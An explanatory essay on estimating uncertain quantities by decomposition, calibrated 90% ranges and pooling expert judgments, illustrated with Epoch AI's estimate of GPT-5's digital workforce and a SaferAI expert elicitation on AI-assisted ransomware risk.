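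A similar effect seems to explain some of the gains in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024). In April 2019, the researchers asked 96 people whether three well-known people would act within 30 days, for example whether Theresa May would call an election. Participants also estimated her chance of winning one, and the lowest chance at which she would take the risk. The researchers combined these two numbers in four ways. Three beat the direct forecasts, partly by pulling the forecasts of people who knew little towards 50%. Under each of the four, about half of the forecasts still scored worse than a flat 50%. The test covered only three events, so the result might have been different in another month.

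More recent tests use AI forecasters and far more questions. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system break each of 500 questions into three to five sub-questions, then research and forecast them. The final forecaster's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. However, it used the sub-forecasts as background instead of multiplying them, and the system researched the sub-questions two days after the main ones, so it may have found newer information.

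Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, did use a different kind of multiplication. Their system calculates a starting probability from a quantitative model, then multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence outside the model. A starting probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If one piece of evidence doubles the odds, they become 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. To avoid double counting, the system merges or discards pieces of evidence that share a cause. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, GPT-5.4 scored 0.123 with this method and 0.134 when it weighed the evidence in prose.

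These results support researching a question in pieces and adjusting a sensible starting probability step by step. They don't test multiplying the chances of five or six stages that must all occur, which is how many forecasts of unprecedented events work. Listing the stages still lets critics say which one they dispute, but a forecaster has little reason to believe the product is more accurate than a direct judgment.

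### The digital-worker estimate, step by step

Decomposition has tended to help with estimating large, uncertain amounts, and the size of a digital workforce is one. Epoch AI was interested in it because of the argument that a shortage of labour may limit economic growth, and that a workforce of AI systems could grow much faster than a human one if companies can double their AI chips within a year.

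Epoch AI estimated each of its two parameters, tokens per day and tokens per human workday, in two ways. The first estimate of tokens per day starts from OpenAI's chips. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, with a 90% range from 800,000 to 1.4 million. Epoch AI's later figures are higher. Of the 1.1 million, 44%, or 480,000, ran models. Epoch AI assumed that these achieved only 5% to 30% of their maximum speed, which gave about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day.

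Generating one token takes about two operations for each active weight in the model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active weights, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing 10^25 operations a day by these figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

The other route starts from usage. Epoch AI multiplied ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each to get 16 trillion tokens a day. It added a quarter for tokens that other companies' software requests directly from the model, for a total of 20 trillion. It blended the two routes into one distribution with a median of 19 trillion. It also checked this against Google's count of more than 30 trillion a day, but that count covers all tokens processed and may include text the models read as well as text they wrote.

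Agreement between the routes is informative because they share no inputs. An error in the number of chips would not affect the count of messages. Since OpenAI cannot send more tokens than its chips can generate, a usage figure far above the chip figure would have shown that one of the inputs was wrong.

Epoch AI converted a human workday into tokens using the speed of thought, which it put at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This estimate assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

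The alternative avoids that assumption by counting the tokens used to complete a task. METR, a research group that tests AI systems on software tasks, records how long each task takes a skilled person. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

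Combining everything gave the published median of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing 19 trillion by 7 million gives about 2.7 million tokens per workday. That is close to the middle of the range from the METR tasks and about eleven times the figure from thinking speed, so the published median depends mostly on software work.

Calculating each parameter in two ways also shows that tokens per workday is less well known than tokens per day. The estimate of tokens per day from usage falls within the range estimated from chips, but the estimate of tokens per workday from thinking speed is 3 to 33 times lower than the estimates from software tasks.

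### The brain comparison, and what the number does not mean

The method that divides computing power by the brain's assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 a day. Dividing 10^25 operations a day by that gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger than 100,000.

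The gap arises because only the brain route depends on the assumption that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. At 19 trillion tokens a day, 10^25 operations comes to about 500 billion per token, so a workday of 2.7 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly a sixtieth of what the brain is assumed to do in 24 hours.

The brain route also assumes 24 hours of brain activity per digital worker, although the unit is an eight-hour workday. Counting only eight hours would triple the answer to about 350,000. The result also depends on the estimate of the brain's speed, which is hard to pin down. An estimate ten times lower would give ten times as many workers.

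Whichever route one prefers, the number expresses a quantity of text in workdays. It does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, since most jobs include tasks that the models could not do with any amount of computing power. It also does not count the AI agents at work, because a few fast agents and many slow ones could generate the same number of tokens. Epoch AI acknowledges that it glossed over how fast the systems run.

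The number also isn't enough to predict how much the economy will change. Epoch AI notes that the world's working population is about two orders of magnitude larger, so even perfect substitutes for human workers would not have caused explosive growth at that scale. But if the same capacity went entirely into AI research, it would far exceed the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimated at around 10,000 people. At $10 per million tokens, the hour-long software task would cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer, so companies would have a strong reason to use the models for any work they could do.

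### Choosing the parts

A good parameter is one that somebody has measured or could measure. Anyone with access to GPT-5 could count the tokens it uses on a task, but nobody can look up the number of operations a brain performs. When a figure is available, the estimator should use it instead of guessing. In the 1994 experiment, giving people the US population instead of making them estimate it might have prevented much of the harm.

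Each part should also be easier to estimate than the whole. To test this on important problems, MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking about 20 people for their estimates and comparing how widely the answers spread. If people agree more closely on the whole than on the parts or their product, it is better not to split the quantity.

It helps to split a quantity into few parts, because each further split adds another error. A split is worthwhile only if it brings in knowledge that the estimator was not already using. The 1975 researchers tried to choose parts that simple arithmetic could combine and that mattered about equally to the answer, so that no effort went into trivial ones. In the digital-worker estimate, the chip route needs the number of chips, the share running models, their speed, how fully they are used and the size of the model. The usage route needs only the number of messages,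 their length and an allowance for other traffic. It has fewer sources of error, but its figure for message length is an assumption.

Finally, any parameter that matters is worth estimating in a second way that shares as few inputs as possible with the first. If both estimates rely on the same press report, their agreement is little evidence that the report is right. When two estimates differ as widely as those for thinking speed and software tasks, the estimator should look for an explanation before choosing a number in between. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people chose a number in between when their estimates disagreed. Here the most likely explanation is that the two figures are for different kinds of work, and averaging them would not reveal that. If the estimator can't narrow the question to one kind of work, the range for that parameter has to cover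 both.

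## Giving each parameter an honest range

Each parameter now needs a 90% range, and most people's first ranges are much too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the true value typically falls inside only 30% to 60% of the time. They also mention a US manufacturer that sized a new factory using its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

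Knowing more about the subject doesn't solve this. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%.

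The experts knew more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth. But their ranges were narrower, so they missed about as often as the novices. For example, a novice who is typically off by 20 points and allows 15 on either side will have about the same miss rate as an expert who is typically off by 10 and allows 7.5.

The experts did slightly better than the students on questions that asked for an amount, at 43% against 36%. The difference came mostly from the students' poor results on questions about the IT industry, where the true amounts averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that novices struggle to make a range wide enough when the numbers are that large. Estimates of scale often involve numbers of this size.

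The researchers described the percentage questions to 136 other students, who expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth 75% of the time. People who receive a 90% range from an expert may therefore discount it, but not enough. The expert's range is still better than a non-expert's because it is closer to the truth and narrower.

### Why first ranges are narrow

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of how people make judgments, attributes narrow ranges to the small number of possibilities people call to mind. In a simplified version, someone thinks of n plausible values and gives the lowest and highest as the range. If the true value is as likely as any of the others to be the lowest or the highest of the n + 1 values, it lies outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1). With three values, the range contains the truth only half the time, and it takes 19 values to reach 90%.

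The theory also explains the finding that people are much better at judging a given range than at producing one. They can compare the range with the values that come to mind, and even a small sample of those values is roughly representative.

People also pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Their ranges were equally wide whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence.

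The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern argue in a LessWrong essay that narrow ranges can be reasonable. In conversation, people want answers that are informative as well as probably true. A dinner guest who promises to arrive around 5:30 is more helpful than one who promises to arrive between 5 and 8, even though the second promise is more likely to be kept. Dorst and Mandelkern think people treat a request for a 90% range as a request for a good guess and largely ignore the unfamiliar percentage. They cite an experiment in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were correct. The average estimate was six, so these people were not 90% confident in their ranges.

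A commenter replied that everyday habits are no excuse when the researcher has specifically asked for 90%. Another said that the behaviour would be irrational if people understood the question and earned money for being calibrated. Dorst answered that such payments are hard to design. If people earn the most when exactly nine of their ten ranges contain the truth, their best strategy is to give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong.

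The defence works well for conversation, but a parameter's range goes into a calculation that uses 90% as the actual probability. If the range is really a 50% range, the final answer will look more certain than it should, and readers will have no way of knowing. An estimator who prefers the narrower range can keep it and label it 50%.

### Ways of asking

The way people ask themselves for a range affects its width. The simplest approach is to ask for both ends at once, but in 2004 the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman proposed asking for each end separately. For a 90% range, the estimator names a value they are 95% sure is too low, then one they are 95% sure is too high. This seems to make people search their memory twice.

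Another approach is to divide the possible values into bins and give each bin a probability, with the probabilities totalling 100%. The 90% range is found by adding up the most likely neighbouring bins until they reach 90%. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, compared this method with the others. The table shows how often the ranges contained the truth.

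| Experiment | Stated confidence | Both ends at once | Each end separately | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison cited by Dorst and Mandelkern | 80% | 39% | 57% | – |
| Haran and colleagues: temperature in Pittsburgh in a month's time, 103 people | 90% | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| Haran and colleagues: temperature in Washington in a month's time, 116 people | 90% | 29% | – | 74% |
| Haran and colleagues: years in which US presidents were first elected, 334 people | 90% | 54% | – | 77% |

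Bins did better every time, but the first two tests by Haran and colleagues are weaker evidence than they look because everyone was predicting the weather in one city at about the same time of year. Each test is therefore closer to a single question than to a hundred. The experiment on presidents covered 16 different answers. Bins doubled the average width of the ranges in that experiment from 18 years to 36, but the ranges still missed more than twice as often as they should have.

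The main challenge comes from Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*. They suspected that people shown a row of bins feel they should put something in most of them, even bins they think are impossible, which would widen the range without making anyone less sure. So in ten experiments they measured confidence by asking people instead how likely their best guess was to be close to the truth.

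In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then spread probabilities across bins of possible scores, some gave a 90% range and some did neither. Fans who used bins thought their prediction was about four percentage points more likely to be within five points of the score than fans who did neither. This extra confidence was unwarranted, since fans overall put the chance at 61% and were right 38% of the time. Across the ten experiments, using bins usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect, apparently because spreading out the probabilities reinforced what people already believed.

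Both teams found that bins give wider ranges, which the estimator needs. But the extra width may not reflect extra doubt, because it also depends on the bin layout. When Haran and colleagues gave people 20 bins instead of 10, they put probability in only about 1.5 times as many, which made their ranges narrower. An estimator who uses bins should try two layouts, and should not take the exercise as support for their best guess.

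Some interviewers ask experts for the low and high ends of a range before the best guess, so that the guess does not pull the ends inwards. This order is harmless, but it does not fix narrow ranges. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested it in three experiments with 550 people in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. They asked people how confident they were in their ranges, then rescaled all the ranges to 80% confidence. The rescaled ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time, and the order made no significant difference. Giving the ends first slightly improved the best guesses when the researchers pooled the experiments, but the effect was not significant in eight of nine separate tests.

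### A calibration exercise

Estimators can find out how narrow their own ranges are by answering 20 questions with ranges, which takes about an hour. *List of Probability Calibration Exercises* collects free sets of questions, or a friend can write some. The questions should cover unrelated subjects, because 20 questions about city populations mostly test whether a person overestimates or underestimates the size of cities. Someone should also have checked the answers. Dorst and Mandelkern gave the height of an aircraft carrier as 252 feet, and a reader pointed out that their source listed this as its width.

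The steps below mostly follow the consultant Douglas Hubbard's training method, as described in another LessWrong post, *How to calibrate your confidence intervals*.

1. Bracket each answer, starting with an absurdly wide range.
2. Apply the equivalent-bet test. Imagine winning $1,000 if the true value is inside the range, or else spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel has less than 90% confidence in the range and should widen it. Anyone who would rather bet on the range should narrow it. The range is right when the two bets are equally attractive.
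3. Repeat the test for each end separately, with a wheel that pays 19 times in 20. For the low end, the bet is that the true value is above it.
4. Assume that the true value turned out to be outside the range, write down the most likely reason, and adjust the range if the reason is convincing.
5. Look up the answers and count the hits.
6. Repeat with new questions.

People are better at judging a given range than at producing one, and the equivalent-bet test makes use of this. It also gives "90%" a concrete meaning. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes a course by Hubbard's company that teaches the test. Its instructors warn that most people choose the wheel over their first range but then don't widen the range enough, so trainees learn to start from extremely wide ranges.

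Considering why an estimate might be wrong may help less than the technique's popularity suggests. In an experiment reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people estimated quantities twice. Some had to consider why their first answer might be wrong, and others had to split the quantity into parts. In every group, 90% ranges contained the true value only 30% to 35% of the time.

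The score is uncertain, because a calibrated person will not get exactly 18 out of 20 every time. The table shows how often three people would get each score. One is calibrated, and the other two have "90%" ranges that contain the truth only 70% and 50% of the time.

| Hits out of 20 | Calibrated (90%) | Really 70% | Really 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 17 to 19 | 75% | 11% | 0.1% |
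| 16 | 9% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 3% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 14 or fewer | 1% | 58% | 98% |

A score of 16 or more is consistent with good calibration, since a calibrated person scores that high about 96% of the time. Someone whose ranges contain the truth half the time will almost always score below 16, but someone whose ranges contain it 70% of the time still has a 24% chance of scoring 16 or more. A score of exactly 16 is slightly more likely to come from someone at 70% than from a calibrated person.

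A 20-question test is much worse at revealing ranges that are too wide. A calibrated person gets all 20 right about one time in eight, and a person whose ranges contain the truth 98% of the time gets all 20 right two times in three. Telling them apart takes around 100 questions, of which a calibrated person will nearly always get between 84 and 95 right. Someone who always gets 20 out of 20 is giving ranges that are too wide, although the LessWrong post advises people to practise until they reach 100% accuracy.

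Scoring seems to be the essential step. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found that people who predicted their own performance and then received feedback became better calibrated, while those who only made predictions did not improve significantly.

### What training achieves

The LessWrong post says that Hubbard's method can turn 90% of people into almost perfect estimators within half a day. Kelly and Mandel tested a version of that claim independently. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took the course, which lasts three to four hours and includes six practice tests with feedback. The analysts were tested about a week before the course and again afterward, usually a day or two later. Each time, they answered 20 questions asking for a 90% range and 20 true/false questions for which they also stated their confidence, all about the populations of large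 cities.

Kelly and Mandel defined bias as confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence. Averaged over both kinds of question, bias fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final figure makes the analysts look better calibrated than they were because the average combines opposite errors. Over the two tests, bias was +34 points on the ranges and −12 points on the true/false questions, where the analysts were already underconfident.

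Training greatly reduced the bias on the ranges (an effect of 1.17 standard deviations) but worsened the underconfidence on the true/false questions (0.37 standard deviations, p = 0.003). Accuracy on the true/false questions was 80% before the course and 76% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

The averages also give a rough estimate of how good the ranges became. Over the two tests, the ranges contained the truth 56% of the time (90 minus 34). Bias averaged over the two kinds of question fell by 20 points, so the two separate falls must add up to 40. Both kinds moved towards less confidence and the ranges moved more, so the share of ranges containing the truth must have risen by between 20 and 40 points, from 36% to 46% before the course to 66% to 76% after it. This is a large improvement for an afternoon's work, but it is well short of 90%.

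Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, not better at sensing when they were likely to be right. If it had improved that sense, the analysts should have become more confident on the true/false questions. Analysts who improved most on one kind of question did not tend to improve on the other (r = −0.10 for bias), even though all the questions were about the same cities. The course also gave far more warnings about overconfidence than about underconfidence.

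The study had no group of analysts who took both tests without the course, so some of the gain could have come from practice. It also did not test whether the gain lasted. But an increase in underconfidence is hard to attribute to practice, and the experiment in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* supports a general shift in confidence. Researchers gave manipulated feedback to people who were telling letters apart or judging the colour of dots. The feedback also changed how confident people were on the other task, without making them more accurate.

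A general shift toward lower confidence is useful to someone who writes ranges, because ranges are nearly always too narrow, but it could do harm elsewhere. Kelly and Mandel point to an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident in their actual work. Training that lowers confidence might have made those forecasts worse.

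### From trivia to open questions

Practice at giving ranges for facts that can be looked up, such as the population of Toronto, is worthwhile only if the skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The evidence on whether it does is thin and mixed.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 predictions about college football over 11 weeks. The harder version of their training took under half an hour and modestly reduced overconfidence, but the researchers call the study exploratory, and they reached the result by matching similar students. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, gave people feedback from a formula that rewards good calibration. The feedback did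 not improve calibration in two experiments with 610 and 871 people.

Practice with bins has a similar record. Haran and colleagues found that people who had used bins gave wider ranges afterwards, about 21 years instead of 16 in the experiment on presidents. Hu and Simmons could not replicate this with a cleaner design. In later experiments for his doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran found the benefit only in some conditions. He suggests that it depends on people noticing a conflict between what they know and the wide spread of the bins.

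The carry-over may be weak because good calibration seems to depend on feedback about similar judgments. The people Kelly and Mandel list as best calibrated are weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all get prompt feedback on the same kind of judgment they will make next. An estimator can imitate them by including practice questions close to the real one. For an estimate about AI companies, these could be last quarter's chip sales, the price of a model released last month or the power use of a particular data centre. A good score on trivia shows that someone can give wide ranges when the question is clear and the answer exists, but not that they will notice when their whole picture of a new technology is wrong.

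### Widening by calculation

People who know that their ranges tend to be too narrow still find it hard to correct them by feel, because they can't tell how much they have already allowed for the problem. One solution is to write down the range that comes naturally, without aiming for a particular confidence level, and then widen it by a fixed factor.

In an early experiment, the decision analysts Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for 50% ranges, but the ranges contained the truth only a third of the time. If an estimator's natural ranges do the same and the errors follow a bell curve, each range extends 0.43 standard deviations on either side of the middle. A true 50% range extends 0.67 and a true 90% range 1.64, so the estimator should multiply the width by about 1.6 to get a 50% range and 3.8 to get a 90% range.

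For quantities uncertain by a factor, the calculation should use a logarithmic scale, where multiplying a width by 1.6 means raising the factor to the power of 1.6. A natural range of 1 million to 4 million is centered on 2 million and extends by a factor of 2 each way. The 50% range extends by a factor of 2^1.6, or about 3, from roughly 670,000 to 6 million. The 90% range extends by a factor of 2^3.8, or about 14, from roughly 140,000 to 28 million.

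The 50% figure is more trustworthy than the 90% one. Dorst and Mandelkern cite estimates that people would have to make their ranges 5 to 17 times wider to be right 90% of the time, far more than the bell curve implies. This is probably because people's worst misses are much larger than a bell curve allows, and these affect a 90% range more than a 50% one. Practising with 50% ranges also gives faster feedback. A calibrated person will get between 6 and 14 of 20 questions right 96% of the time, so 20 questions are enough to detect ranges that are far too wide or far too narrow. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Hubbard describes a two-player version, in which one person names a 50% range and the other bets that the answer is inside or outside it.

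The correction factor should come from the estimator's own record. Mandel and colleagues mention a 2007 experiment in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. Applying Alpert and Raiffa's correction to those 50% ranges would have made them even wider.

### The range for a digital workday

Tokens per workday is a good parameter to practise on. Its published range runs from 0.24 million, the thinking-speed estimate, to 8 million, the highest software estimate. Both values are plausible, whereas the ends of a 90% range should be surprising.

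The equivalent-bet test for the low end is a choice between betting that an average workday takes more than 240,000 tokens and spinning a wheel that wins 19 times in 20. Someone thinking about software would probably take the bet, but someone who also considers translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens, might prefer the wheel and should then lower that end of the range.

Suppose this second person fills in bins as follows:

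| Tokens per workday | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 to 300,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 to 1 million | 23% |
| 1 to 3 million | 35% |
| 3 to 10 million | 20% |
| 10 to 30 million | 8% |
| Over 30 million | 2% |

The low end is the value with 5% of the probability below it. The first bin holds 2%, and the remaining 3% is three-tenths of the second bin's probability, which on a logarithmic scale puts the low end at 100,000 × 3^0.3, or about 140,000. The same method puts the high end at about 20 million. Under these beliefs, the published range of 240,000 to 8 million has only about a 76% chance of containing the true value.

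The bins are invented, and another person could reasonably fill them in differently. If the question covers only software work, they could defend the published range or an even narrower one. If it covers all the work that GPT-5 could do in October 2025, they would have to either widen the range or explain why there is only a 5% chance that the average workday falls below 240,000 tokens.

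## Asking several experts, and asking AI models

It makes sense to ask several people for a parameter's range, because averaging their estimates cancels some of their individual mistakes, though not the ones they all share. If nine experts make independent errors, their average is typically off by a third as much as one expert's estimate. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all read the same press reports, averaging nine estimates cuts the typical error by only a quarter, and averaging a thousand would cut it by less than 30%. A few people who know different things can therefore be more useful than a large panel with one background.

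### Three ways to run a panel

Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate, with reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates, the main arguments and the outliers' reasoning.
3. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

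Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative expert to dominate, and critics can later examine the written reasons. But three rounds typically take three to four months. A 1990 study of accident risks at five US nuclear plants used several hundred experts and took years. Agreement at the end is also weak evidence of accuracy, because some experts may move towards the group to fit in.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings the experts together and aims for one distribution that they can all accept:

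1. The facilitator collects the evidence into a dossier and trains the experts to express judgments as probabilities.
2. Each expert privately gives plausible limits, a median and quartiles, or spreads chips across bins.
3. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group.
4. The experts discuss why their curves differ.
5. They agree on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion.
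6. The facilitator reads back what that distribution implies, such as a 5% chance of exceeding some value, and the group corrects anything it does not believe.

This takes a skilled facilitator and a lot of time, so it suits a few parameters that matter a great deal. Medical researchers use it to set starting distributions for clinical trials. In *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 publications and found some version of SHELF in over half. Only 22 of the 41 reported training the experts. Some researchers worry that the dossier leads experts to treat the exercise as a test and try to match the evidence in it. Morgan and colleagues still recommend it, because otherwise each expert relies only on the evidence they happen to know.

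IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group, then privately revise them. The discussion is meant to expose misread questions and evidence that only one person knew about, and the experts don't have to agree. The organiser then combines the revised answers by calculation.

In IDEA, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for each quantity, along with their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The organiser then converts the ranges to a common confidence level, usually by scaling them in proportion. If an expert gives 20 to 40 with a best guess of 30 and 60% confidence, the distance from the best guess to each end is multiplied by 90/60, which makes the 90% range 15 to 45. That is probably too narrow, because under a bell curve the distance would have to be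 multiplied by about 1.95, giving roughly 10 to 50.

### Weighting experts by their record

The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, tests the experts instead of asking them to agree. They answer the questions of interest along with about ten test questions from their field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

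Each expert then gets two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected shares by chance. Information measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with a flat one covering everybody's answers. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

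Here is how that works for three invented experts, ten test questions and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each of the four intervals | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 64% |
| Bo | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 36% |
| Cy | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.005 | 0% |

Cy gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. Even without the cut-off, Cy's weight would have been less than 1%, because accuracy scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores usually differ by much less. With equal weights, Cy would have counted for a third of the final answer.

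Weights chosen on a set of questions will naturally look good on that set, so they need to be tested on new questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, dropped one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked them on the missing question. He found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this check is unfair to his method, because dropping a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the weights are tested on that question.

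Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*, calculated experts' weights from 80% of the test questions and checked them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a score that multiplies accuracy by information. They scored higher because their distributions were about twice as informative, even though their accuracy was about 75% of the equal-weight value. Someone mainly worried about overprecision could still prefer equal weights.

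Both checks also test only whether skill carries over from one test question to another, so they can't show that it carries over to a quantity nobody has observed. Sometimes the choice of weights matters little. In a study of how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, Lorenz and Fritz report that the performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the equal-weight one, about 120 millimetres.

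### Pooling the answers

There are several ways to average experts' estimates, even with equal weights. Suppose a translator's 90% range for tokens per workday is 100,000 to 400,000, and a programmer's is 2 million to 8 million.

Averaging quantiles means averaging the two low ends, the two medians and the two high ends, here on a logarithmic scale. Averaging distributions means averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value. That is the same as tossing a coin to pick an expert and then drawing a value from that expert's distribution. If both experts' distributions are lognormal, the results are:

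| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Programmer | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million |
| Averaged quantiles | 450,000 | 900,000 | 1.8 million |
| Averaged distributions | 120,000 | 900,000 | 6.9 million |

Averaging quantiles produces a range entirely above the translator's and entirely below the programmer's. It looks like a confident estimate of about 900,000, which neither of them believes. Averaging the distributions instead gives only about a 3% chance that the true value is between 450,000 and 1.8 million.

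Averaging the experts' distributions preserves their disagreement, but the median of the averaged distribution is just as misleading, because it falls between two humps, where there is almost no probability. The organiser should show both humps and ask the experts what kind of work they had in mind.

Averaging quantiles makes more sense than averaging distributions when experts roughly agree and their ranges differ mostly through noise. Averaging distributions gives a wider range in that case, which may still help because experts' own ranges are usually too narrow. Taking the median answer at each percentile protects against one wild answer or a misplaced decimal point, but it also leaves out the views of a well-informed minority. If four of nine experts raise their answers tenfold, the median may not move at all.

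Another way to combine experts' probabilities for a single event is to take the geometric mean of odds. The organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n experts and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose five experts give 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The ordinary average is 14%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 6%.

An advantage of the geometric mean is that experts can update before or after pooling and get the same result. If they agree that a new piece of evidence doubles the odds, the pooled odds double too, which isn't generally true of the ordinary average. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme confidence, and a single expert who says zero makes the pooled answer zero. If the expert who said 1% had said 0.0001%, the pooled answer would fall from 6% to 1%, while the ordinary average would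 barely change.

None of these rules adds up separate evidence. Suppose two doctors both start at 50%, see different and independent test results, and each arrive at 70%. Every rule above returns 70%, but someone who saw both results should be at 84%, because each result multiplied the odds by 7/3, which gives combined odds of 49 to 9. The probabilities alone don't reveal whether the experts saw the same evidence, so procedures that also collect their reasons are more useful.

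### A worked case: AI and ransomware

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to estimate how much AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Its companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine types of attack. Human experts made estimates for one of them, ransomware attacks by criminal groups on small and medium-sized companies.

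The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors, including the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at particular steps and the damage per attack. For each factor, the researchers asked what its value would be if a given test problem were the hardest that an AI system could solve. With five problems of increasing difficulty, this came to about 50 estimates. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, low and high values, a confidence level and written reasons, and they did all of this twice. To save effort, the researchers skipped any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

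Before starting, the experts got advice on forecasting and some simple calibration exercises. Between the two rounds they met online to discuss their answers, and experienced forecasters led these meetings and questioned the experts' reasons.

Instead of asking for a consensus, the researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and gave every expert equal weight, which amounts to averaging the distributions. Each random draw took all its factors from one expert, so that one expert's estimate was never multiplied by another's. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers making 10 attempts each, for a total of 100, and another expects 100 attackers making 100 attempts each, for a total of 10,000. Drawing each factor at random from the pooled answers would give a total of 1,000 half the time, which neither expert expects.

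Experts disagreed much more about amounts, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about amounts grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this difference may partly be because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

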